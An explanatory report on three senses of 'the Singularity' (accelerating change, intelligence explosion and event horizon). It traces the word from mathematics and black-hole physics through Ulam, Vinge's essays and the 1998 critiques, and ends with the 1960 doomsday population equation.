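# Three meanings of "the Singularity": event horizon, accelerating change and intelligence explosion

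## What the word means in mathematics and physics, and the three claims named after it

"The Singularity" is a name that writers on the future of technology give to a break they expect in human history, usually one caused by artificial intelligence (AI). They disagree about what the break is. Some mean the point at which technological change, after speeding up for centuries, becomes too fast for people to follow. Others mean a runaway process in which machines good at designing machines build better ones, which build better ones still. Still others mean a limit on foresight, a date past which nobody now alive can say anything useful about what happens. A person can believe any one of these claims and doubt the rest. For instance, evidence that computers get cheaper every year gives some support to the claim about speed but very little to the claim about foresight.

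The word itself comes from mathematics and physics, and the older meanings still colour the newer ones.

### In mathematics

A function is a rule that turns one number into another. Most functions taught at school are smooth nearly everywhere, so a small change in the input produces a small change in the output. Mathematicians call such functions well behaved. A singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved. MathWorld's *Singularity*, an entry in an online mathematics encyclopedia, describes it as a point where an equation or surface "blows up or becomes degenerate".

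The usual example is 1/x. Its value is 1 at x = 1, 10 at x = 0.1, and 1,000 at x = 0.001. At x = 0 it has no value, because division by zero is undefined. The function behaves normally everywhere else.

A function can also have a singularity without becoming infinite. The function that strips the minus sign from a number, so that −3 becomes 3, has a V-shaped graph. The tip of the V is a singularity because the slope jumps there from −1 to +1 and is undefined at the tip itself. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) wrote that in mathematics the term "implies infinity". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who gave the word its present use, described it more accurately in slides for a talk (Vinge, 2005) as a place where some regularity is lost, and "not necessarily" one where anything becomes infinite.

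Mathematicians also grade singularities by severity. The one in 1/x is fairly mild, since multiplying the function by x gives 1, which has no singularity. An *essential* singularity can't be removed by multiplying by any power of x. Weisstein's *Essential Singularity* gives the example e^(1/z), where e is the constant 2.718... At z = 0.1 the value is about 22,000, and at z = 0.01 it has 44 digits before the decimal point. As z approaches zero from the negative side, the values shrink towards zero instead. Émile Picard proved that if z may also be a complex number (one with a part that is a multiple of the square root of −1), the function takes every possible value infinitely often, with at most one exception, in any neighbourhood of the singularity, however small. Knowing that z is very close to an essential singularity therefore reveals almost nothing about the function's value.

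### In physics

A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that nothing, not even light, can escape. Its centre is called the singularity and its edge is called the event horizon. Much of the confusion about the technological Singularity starts with mixing up the two.

The singularity is the centre of a black hole, where general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts that matter is crushed to infinite density. According to NASA's *Black Hole Anatomy*, astronomers do not know whether this is a physical structure or a purely mathematical one, and the infinity may only mark the limit of the theory, beyond which quantum effects matter. Philosophers of physics are even warier of treating it as an object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes a singularity as a breakdown in spacetime. Locations exist only where the geometry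 is well-behaved, so a singularity has no location. The most widely accepted definition therefore calls a spacetime singular if some path through it stops after a finite length and cannot be extended, so that a traveller on it would, roughly, "run out of world".

The edge is the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can return. Light from inside cannot get out, so an outside observer can learn nothing about what happens there. General relativity does not fail at the horizon, and a traveller falling through it could not tell from local measurements that she was crossing it. Once inside, she could not get back out, and the centre would lie in her future whichever way she moved.

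General relativity stops working at the centre of a black hole but still works at the horizon, where the limit is that no information from inside can get out. Someone who says that we cannot see past a certain date is talking about a horizon, even if they call it a "singularity".

### What Ulam reported of von Neumann

*John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958) contains the first well-known use of the word for human history. Stanislaw Ulam wrote it in memory of his friend von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who created much of game theory, did early work on electronic computing, and died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. He wrote that these seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

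Ulam joins two ideas there, acceleration and a break in human affairs. He does not mention thinking machines or minds greater than human ones. Three pages later he describes von Neumann's work on computing machines, automata and the nervous system, but he does not connect any of it with the singularity. The remark just before the famous sentence is about culture, specifically von Neumann's fear that people might one day stop caring about abstract science. Vinge (1993) noticed the gap in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, observing that von Neumann seemed to be "still thinking of normal progress".

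Ulam does not mention prediction either. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge took von Neumann to have meant that the situation would become "unknowable". Vinge was reading something into the text, because human affairs as we know them could end even if somebody had a fair idea of what would replace them.

It is also uncertain whether "essential singularity" was von Neumann's expression or Ulam's gloss on him. Kurzweil puts the sentence in quotation marks as von Neumann's, but Ulam was paraphrasing. Ulam uses no quotation marks here, although he does when he quotes von Neumann a few lines earlier, and he gives no date for the conversation. The papers of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) include the draft that Ulam sent on 30 December 1957 to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who then directed the Institute for Advanced Study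 in Princeton, where von Neumann had worked. Ulam called the draft "written in haste", and it already contains the sentence as later printed, so an editor did not introduce the wording.

It is unclear whether either man meant "essential singularity" in the technical sense, but there is a hint that Ulam did. On the next page he writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is already known, and it fails at singularities. Together, the two phrases suggest forecasting by continuing the curve of history up to a point that no continuation can pass through. This reading may put too much weight on a remembered conversation, and "essential" is also an ordinary English word.

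The remark is weak evidence about the future in any case. Ulam says von Neumann made remarkably good forecasts of the Second World War, but then wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once.

### The three claims

Later writers differed in how they filled in what Ulam had left open. This report uses the division in Yudkowsky (2007). Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and himself an advocate of the intelligence explosion claim, gave each claim a modest "core" version and an extreme "strong" one.

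- *Accelerating change*, the claim most associated with Kurzweil, is in its core version that technological change feeds on itself and so keeps getting faster, which makes the recent past a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong version adds that the acceleration follows curves so smooth that one can read off them, with fair precision, when particular inventions will arrive, AI among them.
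- *Intelligence explosion*, which goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good and his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), is in its core version that minds better than ours at designing minds could design better ones again, in a loop that reinforces itself. In the strong version each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence (minds that far surpass the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) before it runs into physical limits.
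- *Event horizon*, the claim most associated with Vinge, is in its core version that minds greater than human will make a future different in kind from the present, and stranger than most science fiction. The strong version is that to know what a smarter mind would do you would have to be that smart yourself, so that nobody can predict anything about the world after such minds exist.

Different facts would count for and against each of these claims. Accelerating change is about speed, and it can be checked against the historical record if there is something to measure. The intelligence explosion is about a cause. Whether it happens depends on how much each improvement in a mind helps with making the next, and records of the steam engine or the transistor are little help in judging that. The event horizon is about knowledge, and the dispute is over how much a lesser mind can work out about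 a greater one. For example, a weak chess player facing a grandmaster can be quite sure who will win without being able to predict the grandmaster's next move.

Sorted this way, Ulam's sentence is the core version of accelerating change together with a break whose cause he does not give.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Only some kinds of growth contain a singularity in the mathematician's sense, and the commonest kind does not.

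A savings account that pays 5 percent a year, compounded continuously, doubles about every 14 years, whether it holds a hundred dollars or a hundred million. Growth with a constant doubling time is called *exponential*. The balance eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite on every date. Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with the tale of the inventor of chess, who asked the emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. By the last square the total is about 18 million trillion grains, a ruinous but finite amount.

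Now suppose that the interest rate rises in proportion to the balance. The rate starts at 5 percent and climbs smoothly, reaching 10 percent when the balance has doubled and 20 percent when it has doubled again. The first doubling takes 10 years, the second 5 and the third 2.5. This is *hyperbolic growth*, in which the doubling time shrinks so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

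| Years needed for each doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Hyperbolic growth | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 |

If the lower row is continued, its sum approaches 20 years but never passes it, so the formula fits infinitely many doublings into the first 20 years. At year 20 the formula has the same sort of singularity as 1/x at zero, because it is the same function, with x standing for the time left. By then the fixed-rate account, which also began at 5 percent, has not quite tripled.

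A shrinking doubling time does not by itself produce a mathematical singularity. Kurzweil argues that technology shows "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Successive doubling times then shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Unlike the fractions in the table, these have an infinite sum, so there is no final date and the curve stays finite throughout. Kurzweil agrees that, strictly speaking, "the growth rates remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and says the break is how things look to people who cannot keep up. What he calls a singularity is therefore not one in the mathematical sense. An ordinary exponential curve does not even have a special point at which it turns steep, because its doubling time is the same everywhere.

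A hyperbolic curve goes to infinity at a finite date. Since no bank balance, population or computer can become infinite, any real quantity that has grown hyperbolically up to now must leave the curve before that date. The formula can't be used to predict whether it will then level off, collapse or turn into something else. Many physicists similarly take the infinite density at the centre of a black hole as a sign that the theory predicting it stops applying there.

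In order of date, the main places where people have made these claims, or have seen them put to some test, are:

- 1960: the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fit a hyperbolic curve to world population and work out the date at which it becomes infinite.
- 1965: Good publishes his argument for an intelligence explosion.
- 1983 and 1993: Vinge gives the word its modern use, first in a magazine column and then in a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored.
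- 2001: Kurzweil sets out his law of accelerating returns.
- 2025 and 2026: AI systems take on a growing share of AI research.
- 2025 and 2026: public figures announce that "the Singularity" has begun.

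## Vernor Vinge's essays and the claim that the future becomes unknowable

Vernor Vinge wrote about greater-than-human minds for years before he named what would follow them. The hero of his story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is a chimpanzee with human intelligence, the first subject of an experiment in amplifying minds. In a 2003 interview, Vinge told Jayme Lynn Blaschke that he first used the word "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel at a conference of AI researchers. He followed this with a 900-word column in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983.

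### The 1983 column

In the column's best-known sentences, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints, Vinge predicts that we will soon create intelligences greater than our own. Human history will then have reached an "impenetrable" transition, which he compares to the tangled space-time at a black hole's centre, and the world after it will be "far beyond our understanding". Here Vinge makes the event horizon claim, that greater minds will bring a future we cannot understand, and adds very little to it. He does not mention here that technology is speeding up, or that the new minds would build better ones.

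The physics is slightly off, because Vinge took the name from the centre of a black hole and the impenetrability from its horizon.

Vinge's evidence in 1983 came from his own field, science fiction. He wrote that the prospect of such minds already troubled a number of science-fiction writers, because it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. To set a story more than a century ahead, he argued, a writer needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

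### All three claims in the 1993 paper

Vinge's paper for the NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993 is much longer and contains all three claims in its first few paragraphs.

"The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993) opens with accelerating change. Vinge calls the acceleration of technological progress "the central feature of this century" and says the break he expects will come from the creation of entities more intelligent than people. He sees four routes to it: artificial intelligence, computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that a person and a machine together count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware. Hardware had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years mostly because of that trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed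 out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

That window has four years left. Vinge was less exact about its end in Kelly (1995), *Singular Visionary*, an interview for *Wired*, where he gave it fifty years. But he repeated the original range in *Superhuman Imagination*, a 2007 interview for *Reason*.

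Vinge then turns to the intelligence explosion. He argues that progress will be faster once greater-than-human minds drive it, and he sees no reason why it should not include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He supports this with an analogy. Natural selection tests an adaptation by letting animals live or die with it, so the world acts as its own simulator. Humans can run "what if" simulations in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that run such simulations at much higher speeds should surpass us by as much as we surpass other animals. Vinge quotes I. J. Good's 1965 argument and credits Good with capturing the essence of the runaway process, but thinks he did not pursue its most disturbing consequences.

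Then comes the event horizon. At this point, Vinge writes, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

Vinge treats superhuman intelligence as the essence of the Singularity, although readers have usually taken unpredictability to be his central idea. After quoting Ulam's report of von Neumann, he adds that for him "the superhumanity is the essence", since without it we would only get a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. Some pages later, while imagining how AI might fail, he calls the "intellectual runaway" the essence. The paper presents the limit on foresight as a consequence of the arrival of superhuman minds. So if such minds came and people had foreseen much of what they did, the event Vinge described would still have happened. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who separated three meanings of the word in 1998, thought Vinge had left even this unclear.

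Later accounts combine the claims even more closely. In *Vernor Vinge*, a summary of a talk from 2007, Brand says in two sentences that technologies accelerate themselves into a transformation, that what lies beyond it is unknowable, and that self-educating AIs drive it.

The analogy with natural selection is the weakest part of the 1993 argument. The economist Robin Hanson, in a message of 7 September 1998 called *Clarifying Timing Claims*, took it to mean that progress speeds up when the processors that do the thinking get faster. He objected that progress sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, while the human brain ran at the same speed, and that computers became vastly faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress. The programmer Hal Finney replied that computers might still have been too small a share of the world's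 total thinking power to make a difference. That is possible, but it leaves the analogy without any evidence of its own.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguishes two ways in which a mind could be greater than human. A *weakly* superhuman mind is equivalent to a human mind but runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day. A *strongly* superhuman mind would be better in some way that speed alone can't supply. Vinge finds it hard to say how, so he asks the reader to imagine a dog's mind sped up enormously. Presumably, even "a thousand years of doggy living" would not give the dog any human insight.

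The claim that the future becomes unknowable depends on the strong kind of superintelligence. A human mind that merely ran faster, the weak kind, would think too quickly for people to keep up, but they could in principle have had the same thoughts given enough time. Vinge noticed that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and he believed that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind.

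Vinge makes some of those guesses in the closing pages. He suggests that strongly superhuman minds would communicate at widely varying bandwidths, some far higher than that of speech. Pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and a self could grow or shrink to fit the problem. He expects our idea of good and evil not to fit such a world, because it assumes isolated, unchanging minds joined by slow links. All of this may be wrong, but Vinge describes life after superhuman intelligence and gives reasons for his description, so he does not treat that life as completely unknowable.

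The dog example is also a problem for Vinge, because his argument from faster simulations supports only the weak kind of superhumanity. The philosopher Max More, commenting on Vinge's idea in 1998, pointed out that a very fast dog still cannot play chess, and he doubted that fast human-level minds would find it easy to build strongly superhuman ones. Vinge had allowed that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first. The claim about foresight therefore depends on whether fast minds could do the rewiring, which is a question about the intelligence explosion.

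### The wall in front of the novelists

Vinge thought that writers of "hard" science fiction, which tries to respect known science, were the first to feel the problem, because their work required them to think through in detail what technology might do. They had once been able to place the incomprehensible millions of years in the future, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future", and it was close. Galactic empires had once seemed like something only posthumans would have, and by 1993 Vinge thought the same even of interplanetary ones.

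In 2003 Vinge described to Blaschke some of the ways novelists had got round the problem of an unknowable future. A writer can have a huge disaster send civilisation back to a lower technological level. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge divided the galaxy into Zones that limit how far progress can go. Other writers keep the superhuman minds offstage, by force or by luck, so that the story can still be about human-scale characters.

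The wall is a real difficulty for novelists, but it is poor evidence about forecasting. A novel needs characters whose thoughts the reader can follow, and, as Vinge remarked, neither he nor his audience was posthuman. People can make forecasts without following anyone's thoughts in that way. A demographer, for instance, can estimate how many people will live in a city in thirty years without being able to write any of their conversations.

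A July 1998 post on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, made a similar distinction. People in 1798 could not predict 1898, and science-fiction writers routinely get the future wrong, but the horizon that worried Vinge, according to the post, was the inability to imagine the possibilities at all. The post then offered Benjamin Franklin as a counterexample, saying he had already thought of cryonics, the preservation of the dead for later revival.

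### Why he chose the word

In the slides for his 2005 talk, Vinge gave his reasons for the name. He had in mind both the mathematical sense, a loss of regularity, and the sense in physics, a place where the rules profoundly change and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". He added, with a smiley, "the apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism".

"Less knowable" is a much weaker claim than "impenetrable". Vinge had explained the metaphor similarly in 1998, in his answer to a group of critics. He wrote that he liked the physicists' term because it marks the point at which a simple model breaks down and "some more complicated description is necessary". That happens often in science, and it doesn't end prediction. For example, a formula for the volume of liquid water stops working at the freezing point, and a different formula then covers ice.

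In the same talk, Vinge compared the Singularity with the printing press, agriculture, fire, the rise of humankind among the animals and the beginnings of life, and said the rise of humankind was "perhaps" the closest comparison. He had already used it in 1993, and most of the argument that the future becomes unknowable depends on it.

### The argument in steps

Vinge never set the case out formally. Put together from his various texts, the strong version runs roughly like this:

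1. People will create minds that surpass ours in every intellectual respect, and not only in speed.
2. From then on, those minds will decide most of what happens.
3. Nobody can predict what a mind will do without being able to think what it thinks.
4. We could no more think what those minds think than a goldfish can think what we think.
5. So we can predict nothing about the world after such minds exist.

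Vinge gave the reason for step 2 in a 2001 interview, also quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. He said that because "the creative impetus would not be from us", the result would be "in some sense unknowable". Step 4 is the comparison with animals. Vinge varied the animal, and by 2007 he was using a flatworm at the opera. The conclusion also depends on step 3, which usually goes unstated.

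The most careful examination of the argument took place in 1998, when Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the Singularity alone. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations on the subject had ranged too widely to examine any one idea for long. Thirteen people commented, but Good, who was also invited, did not. Vinge answered each of the thirteen, and two weeks of open discussion followed on the Extropians list. Most people Vinge had talked to before had doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. He was struck that the 1998 commentators mostly accepted this possibility and instead attacked the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

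### Bostrom on steering and values

Bostrom pointed out that the conclusion is a strong one, since it means that we have no knowledge of the world after superhuman minds and cannot get any. Somebody who believed this would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, because nobody could anticipate the consequences of any action taken now.

This shows that nobody can consistently hold the conclusion and also give advice, though the conclusion could still be true, because steering events may be hopeless. Vinge wanted to give advice. In the abstract of his 1993 paper he asked whether people can guide events so that they survive, and in 1998 he called speculating about superhuman minds a matter of life and death if the change came slowly. He was gloomier about a sudden change. In his 2005 slides he defined a hard takeoff as a transition that might take less than 100 hours and give no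 obvious warning, and he thought it might be beyond any rational planning. The problem in that case is a lack of time, which would remain even if the new minds were easy to understand.

Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He reasoned that more matter and energy are useful for almost any purpose, so the prediction does not require knowing the superintelligence's purpose. If several superintelligences competed, he thought economic reasoning should predict some of their behaviour.

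Bostrom's more ambitious argument was about values. He reasoned that people will make or become the first superintelligences, and so should be able to influence what they want. With very advanced technology, these minds would be good at making the world fit their wishes. To predict the outcome, one should therefore find out what their makers value. Bostrom supposed that only a few values were likely, and that each would lead to a different future, with as much as possible of the thing valued.

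If a very capable mind wants something, the world will probably come to contain more of it. But Bostrom's view that a superintelligence would end up with unintended values only if somebody made a serious mistake now looks too hopeful. Giving a machine the values its makers intend is a large unsolved problem, and those makers may not agree on their values. Still, if the future is hard to predict because we don't know what the minds in it will want, it becomes more predictable as people learn to shape and check what machines want.

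The physicist Michael Nielsen wrote that we can make predictions without being certain, as long as we do not give every possible future the same probability. Before the 1996 American election, for example, a forecaster could not be sure that Clinton would beat Dole but could reasonably put the chance very high. Nielsen thought we could at least rule some things out, since the laws of physics apply to superhuman minds too. If relativity is right, they will very probably not send signals faster than light. They also will not build a device that copies unknown quantum states, because two groups of researchers showed in 1982, using only facts known since the 1920s, that such copying is impossible. Vinge had once suggested that any goal humans could state and objectively measure might become attainable, but he accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that were not.

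### Hanson on the goldfish

Hanson disputed step 4. The comparison with a goldfish assumes that minds can be ranked by ability, and that no creature can understand anything much above its own level. Hanson thought that the sciences of language, logic and computation instead supported a sharp distinction between general systems, which can express a very wide range of ideas, and restricted systems, which can't. A goldfish can't understand us because it can't think abstractly. Humans can, and we have learned a lot about minds in general, so we should be able to understand a good deal about minds that outdo us in many ways. Groups of people also understand things that no single member does. Hanson expected the future to be harder to predict the further ahead we look, as usual, but saw no point beyond which it becomes unknowable.

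Another of the thirteen, Damien Sullivan, made the point in terms of computation. A person with enough paper and patience can carry out any procedure a computer can. The gap between us and a superhuman mind might therefore resemble the gap between a computer with little memory and one with a lot, which can in principle run the same programs. Sullivan saw no evidence for a gap like the one between a wristwatch and a computer, where the wristwatch can't run the computer's programs at all.

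But understanding that is possible in principle may be very slow. Working through a billion elementary steps by hand, at one step per second, would take a person more than thirty years, while a modern processor does it in about a second. The July 1998 post conceded this with an example from code-breaking. An old computer might eventually work out the keys of a much newer one that changes them every day, and though the keys would be out of date by then, "it would still be understanding". Such late understanding is of little use for predicting what happens next. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that we could never understand superhuman minds than against the claim that we could not anticipate them.

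The animal comparison also proves less than it seems, even leaving aside abstract thought. In the discussion on the list, Finney asked how well insects predict people. A butterfly understands nothing about human society, but its behaviour contains a crude model of the world in which large animals are threats to avoid, and that model is right often enough. Lice and cockroaches have benefited greatly from living with humans. So a much lesser creature can get right the few things about a greater one that matter to it, although people want more than that from a forecast.

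### Whether the claim stops inquiry

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher and another of the thirteen, objected that the word "unknowable" ended discussion. In his experience, people would say that nobody can predict anything about the world after superhuman minds, and the conversation would stop, much as it might when a believer invokes the will of God. Hanson took up the point and called the word a "mental block". He complained that many of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to analyse the subject, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

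An idea can have bad effects and still be true, so this objection doesn't show whether the claim is correct. But there is also an argument behind the objection. Hanson had written on the list that July that even if we knew nothing about a subject, we might still learn something about it by trying. To give up, he added, "You need a much stronger argument" than present ignorance. The animal comparison was supposed to be that argument, but it isn't strong enough.

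### Vinge's reply

Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only some points that gave him an intuition the other way. Several of them drew on analogies with distributed computer systems, and he apologised for assuming that superhuman minds would resemble these. He then reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He thought this "mild form" was still very credible.

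Vinge kept the strong form as an intuition, but said that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On this view, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human one. It would rest on a far larger unconscious, much as our own awareness probably rests on a great deal of activity we never notice. Such a mind would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, which Vinge found "fairly imaginable".

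The matter might have rested there, but Vinge went on using the strong words.

| Year | Where | The world after superhuman minds |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | *Omni* column | "far beyond our understanding" |
| 1993 | Symposium paper | "our models must be discarded" |
| 1995 | Interview with Kelly | "completely unknowable" |
| 1998 | Reply to critics | "qualitatively less understandable" |
| 2003 | Interview with Blaschke | "intrinsically unknowable" |
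| 2005 | Conference talk | "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" |
| 2007 | Interview for Reason | as unimaginable "as opera is to a flatworm" |

Vinge tended to use the mild wording in the 1998 reply and the 2005 talk, where he was explaining the idea to people who knew it, and the strong wording in interviews, where he had a sentence or two, so the differences don't show a steady retreat. Even the interviews are inconsistent. In the one that contains "completely unknowable", Kelly offered Vinge an imaginary return ticket through time, and Vinge chose to go fifty years into the future because he would come back with information that might be profitable.

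### Chess and the missing premise

None of this directly addresses step 3, the claim that predicting a mind requires thinking its thoughts. Yudkowsky later tested that claim with chess.

Suppose a weak chess player faces Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. If she could always say where Kasparov would move, she could play as well as he does by asking herself what he would do in her position. She can't play that well, so she can't predict his moves. Step 3 is therefore right about moves, but she can still predict with great confidence that Kasparov will win.

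She is confident because she knows what he is trying to do and that he is much better at it than she is, not because she can follow his reasoning. The chess rating system makes a similar prediction from two numbers. If one player's rating is 800 points above another's, the formula gives the stronger player an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−800/400)), or about 0.99 points per game, without using any information about openings or tactics.

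Yudkowsky has a version in which an onlooker too weak to tell two masters apart watches Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster. In any given position, she would guess the same move for either player, whichever looks best to her. Her belief that Kasparov is the better player doesn't change these guesses, but it does lead her to expect him to win.

Suppose a weaker player assigns a probability to each move Kasparov might make, and a program picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. If she has judged her own uncertainty well, she will find the program's moves about as hard to predict as Kasparov's, but the program will play terribly. The unpredictability of a stronger mind therefore differs from that of dice, because Kasparov's surprising moves all tend towards a win, and the better he is, the more certain that win becomes.

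But chess makes this easy, because the rules define winning and Kasparov wants to win. If he might instead be trying to lose, or to arrange the pieces in a pattern he finds pretty, an onlooker could infer hardly anything from his skill about how the game will end. No such rules define a superintelligence's aims. To predict the outcome, one would therefore have to answer Bostrom's question of what such a mind would want and, if there were several with opposed aims, know which was the strongest.

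### Three kinds of not knowing

"Unknowable" covers at least three failures, and a person can suffer from any one of them without the others.

A person may not know the *means* by which a mind will get what it wants, just as a weak chess player doesn't know which moves Kasparov will use to win. The claim that we could not name a strongly superhuman mind's inventions or strategies in advance survives all the objections. It is close to a truism, since anyone who could name them would be as inventive as that mind. Vinge's remark about the creative impetus no longer coming from us supports only this claim.

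The strong claim that the future becomes unknowable fails when applied to the *outcome*, the state of the world that results. Physical law rules some outcomes out, some resources are useful for nearly any purpose, and if we know what a capable mind wants, we know where things are heading. A weaker claim holds, which is that outcomes will be harder to foresee than they are now for as long as we don't know what the minds in charge want. This limit can be severe, but it isn't fixed, and it would be just as severe if those minds were merely fast.

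A person may also fail to understand the result even when it is in front of her, as a flatworm would fail to understand an opera. Someone with no mathematics may correctly predict that a great mathematician will prove a certain theorem, yet be unable to follow the proof. Of the three difficulties, this is closest to what Vinge, who wrote of selves that merge and divide, seems to have cared about most, and it is the hardest to settle. Hanson's point about abstract thought is a good reason to expect that people could grasp such a world in outline, with patient explanation. Bostrom rejected unpredictability, but he allowed that people might know in the abstract what the future would contain and still have no feeling for what living in it would be like. In that sense, he thought, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Nobody in the exchange was able to show whether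 there are also ideas that no explanation could get across.

The mild form of Vinge's claim goes no further than this, and Hanson wrote in *Clarifying Timing Claims* that it was hard to object to. He concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though for some reason Vinge still liked the word. Hanson continued to dispute the timing. Most thoughtful people would grant that we might find it very hard to envision our descendants a billion years from now, but Vinge expected a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman machine. The arguments about goldfish and chess do not address whether anything can grow that fast.

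## The 1960 doomsday equation, a growth curve that reaches infinity

For most of recorded history, world population grew at an ever faster rate. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted this growth with an equation in which the population becomes infinite late in 2026. The paper's full title gives the day as Friday 13 November. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, and they meant the date partly as a joke. But the equation has a real singularity in the mathematical sense, and they used that word for it, two years after Ulam published his recollection of von Neumann.

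### The equation and its solution

If births and deaths per person stay constant, a population grows exponentially. Biologists who want to allow for crowding usually assume instead that the percentage growth rate falls as the population rises. The curve then flattens out, and it fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes fairly well. Von Foerster and colleagues thought people might be different, so they let the percentage rise with the population. Their equation is

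dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k)

Here N is the number of people and dN/dt is the number added per year. The constant a sets the pace, and k determines how strongly growth depends on population size. Dividing dN/dt by N gives the growth rate, aN^(1/k). When k = 1, doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate, as with the savings account whose interest rate rose in proportion to the balance.

The solution is easiest to see through the quantity 1/N^(1/k), which gets smaller as N gets larger. According to the equation, it falls by the same amount, a/k, every year. Anything that falls by a fixed amount every year reaches zero on some definite date. If that date is t0, then 1/N^(1/k) = (a/k)(t0 − t), which rearranges to

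N = K/(t0 − t)^k

where K stands for (k/a)^k. At t0 the denominator is zero and N is infinite.

This happens for any positive value of k. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, point out that the growth rate need only rise with some positive power of the population, however small. The form of von Foerster and colleagues' equation therefore already implied a doomsday, and they needed the data only to estimate its date.

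### Fitting the curve

They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that looked like copies of others. The best fit gave t0 = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, K = 179 billion and k = 0.990. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent.

Since k is almost 1, the population in billions is roughly 179 divided by the number of years left. The population doubles when the years left halve, so each doubling takes about half the time remaining. With 66 years to go, as in 1960, the next doubling takes about 33 years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that a doubling would have taken five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. The exact fraction for k = 0.99 is 1 − 2^(−1/0.99), or 0.503, which the 1960 paper's general formula also gives. The paper prints 0.445, which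 looks like an arithmetic error.

Von Foerster and colleagues defended their date by arguing that, with this equation and the evidence of his own time, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They themselves had to extrapolate only 4 percent beyond their last data point. But the curve doubles fewer than five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and infinitely often in the 69 years after that, so a good fit up to 1958 is little guide to whether growth would follow the curve through later doublings.

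The early estimates are also very uncertain. The curve gives about 95 million people at the time of Christ. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, estimates 170 million for the year 1, and Johansen and Sornette estimate roughly 300 million. The 7 percent figure therefore depends a good deal on which estimates one accepts.

### The curve and the real population

The table below uses Kremer's figures for the real population up to 1990. The population reached 6 billion in 1999, according to Johansen and Sornette, and 8 billion in 2022, according to *News just in*, by the mathematician Hart (2026). *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) gives about 8.3 billion for this autumn. The formula's values are for the middle of each year, except in the last row.

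| Date | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | just over 6 |
| 2020 | 29 | just under 8 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 |

The formula predicted population well for thirty years, though its estimates were too low. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population in 1994, halfway to the doomsday date, was still higher than the formula predicted. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993.

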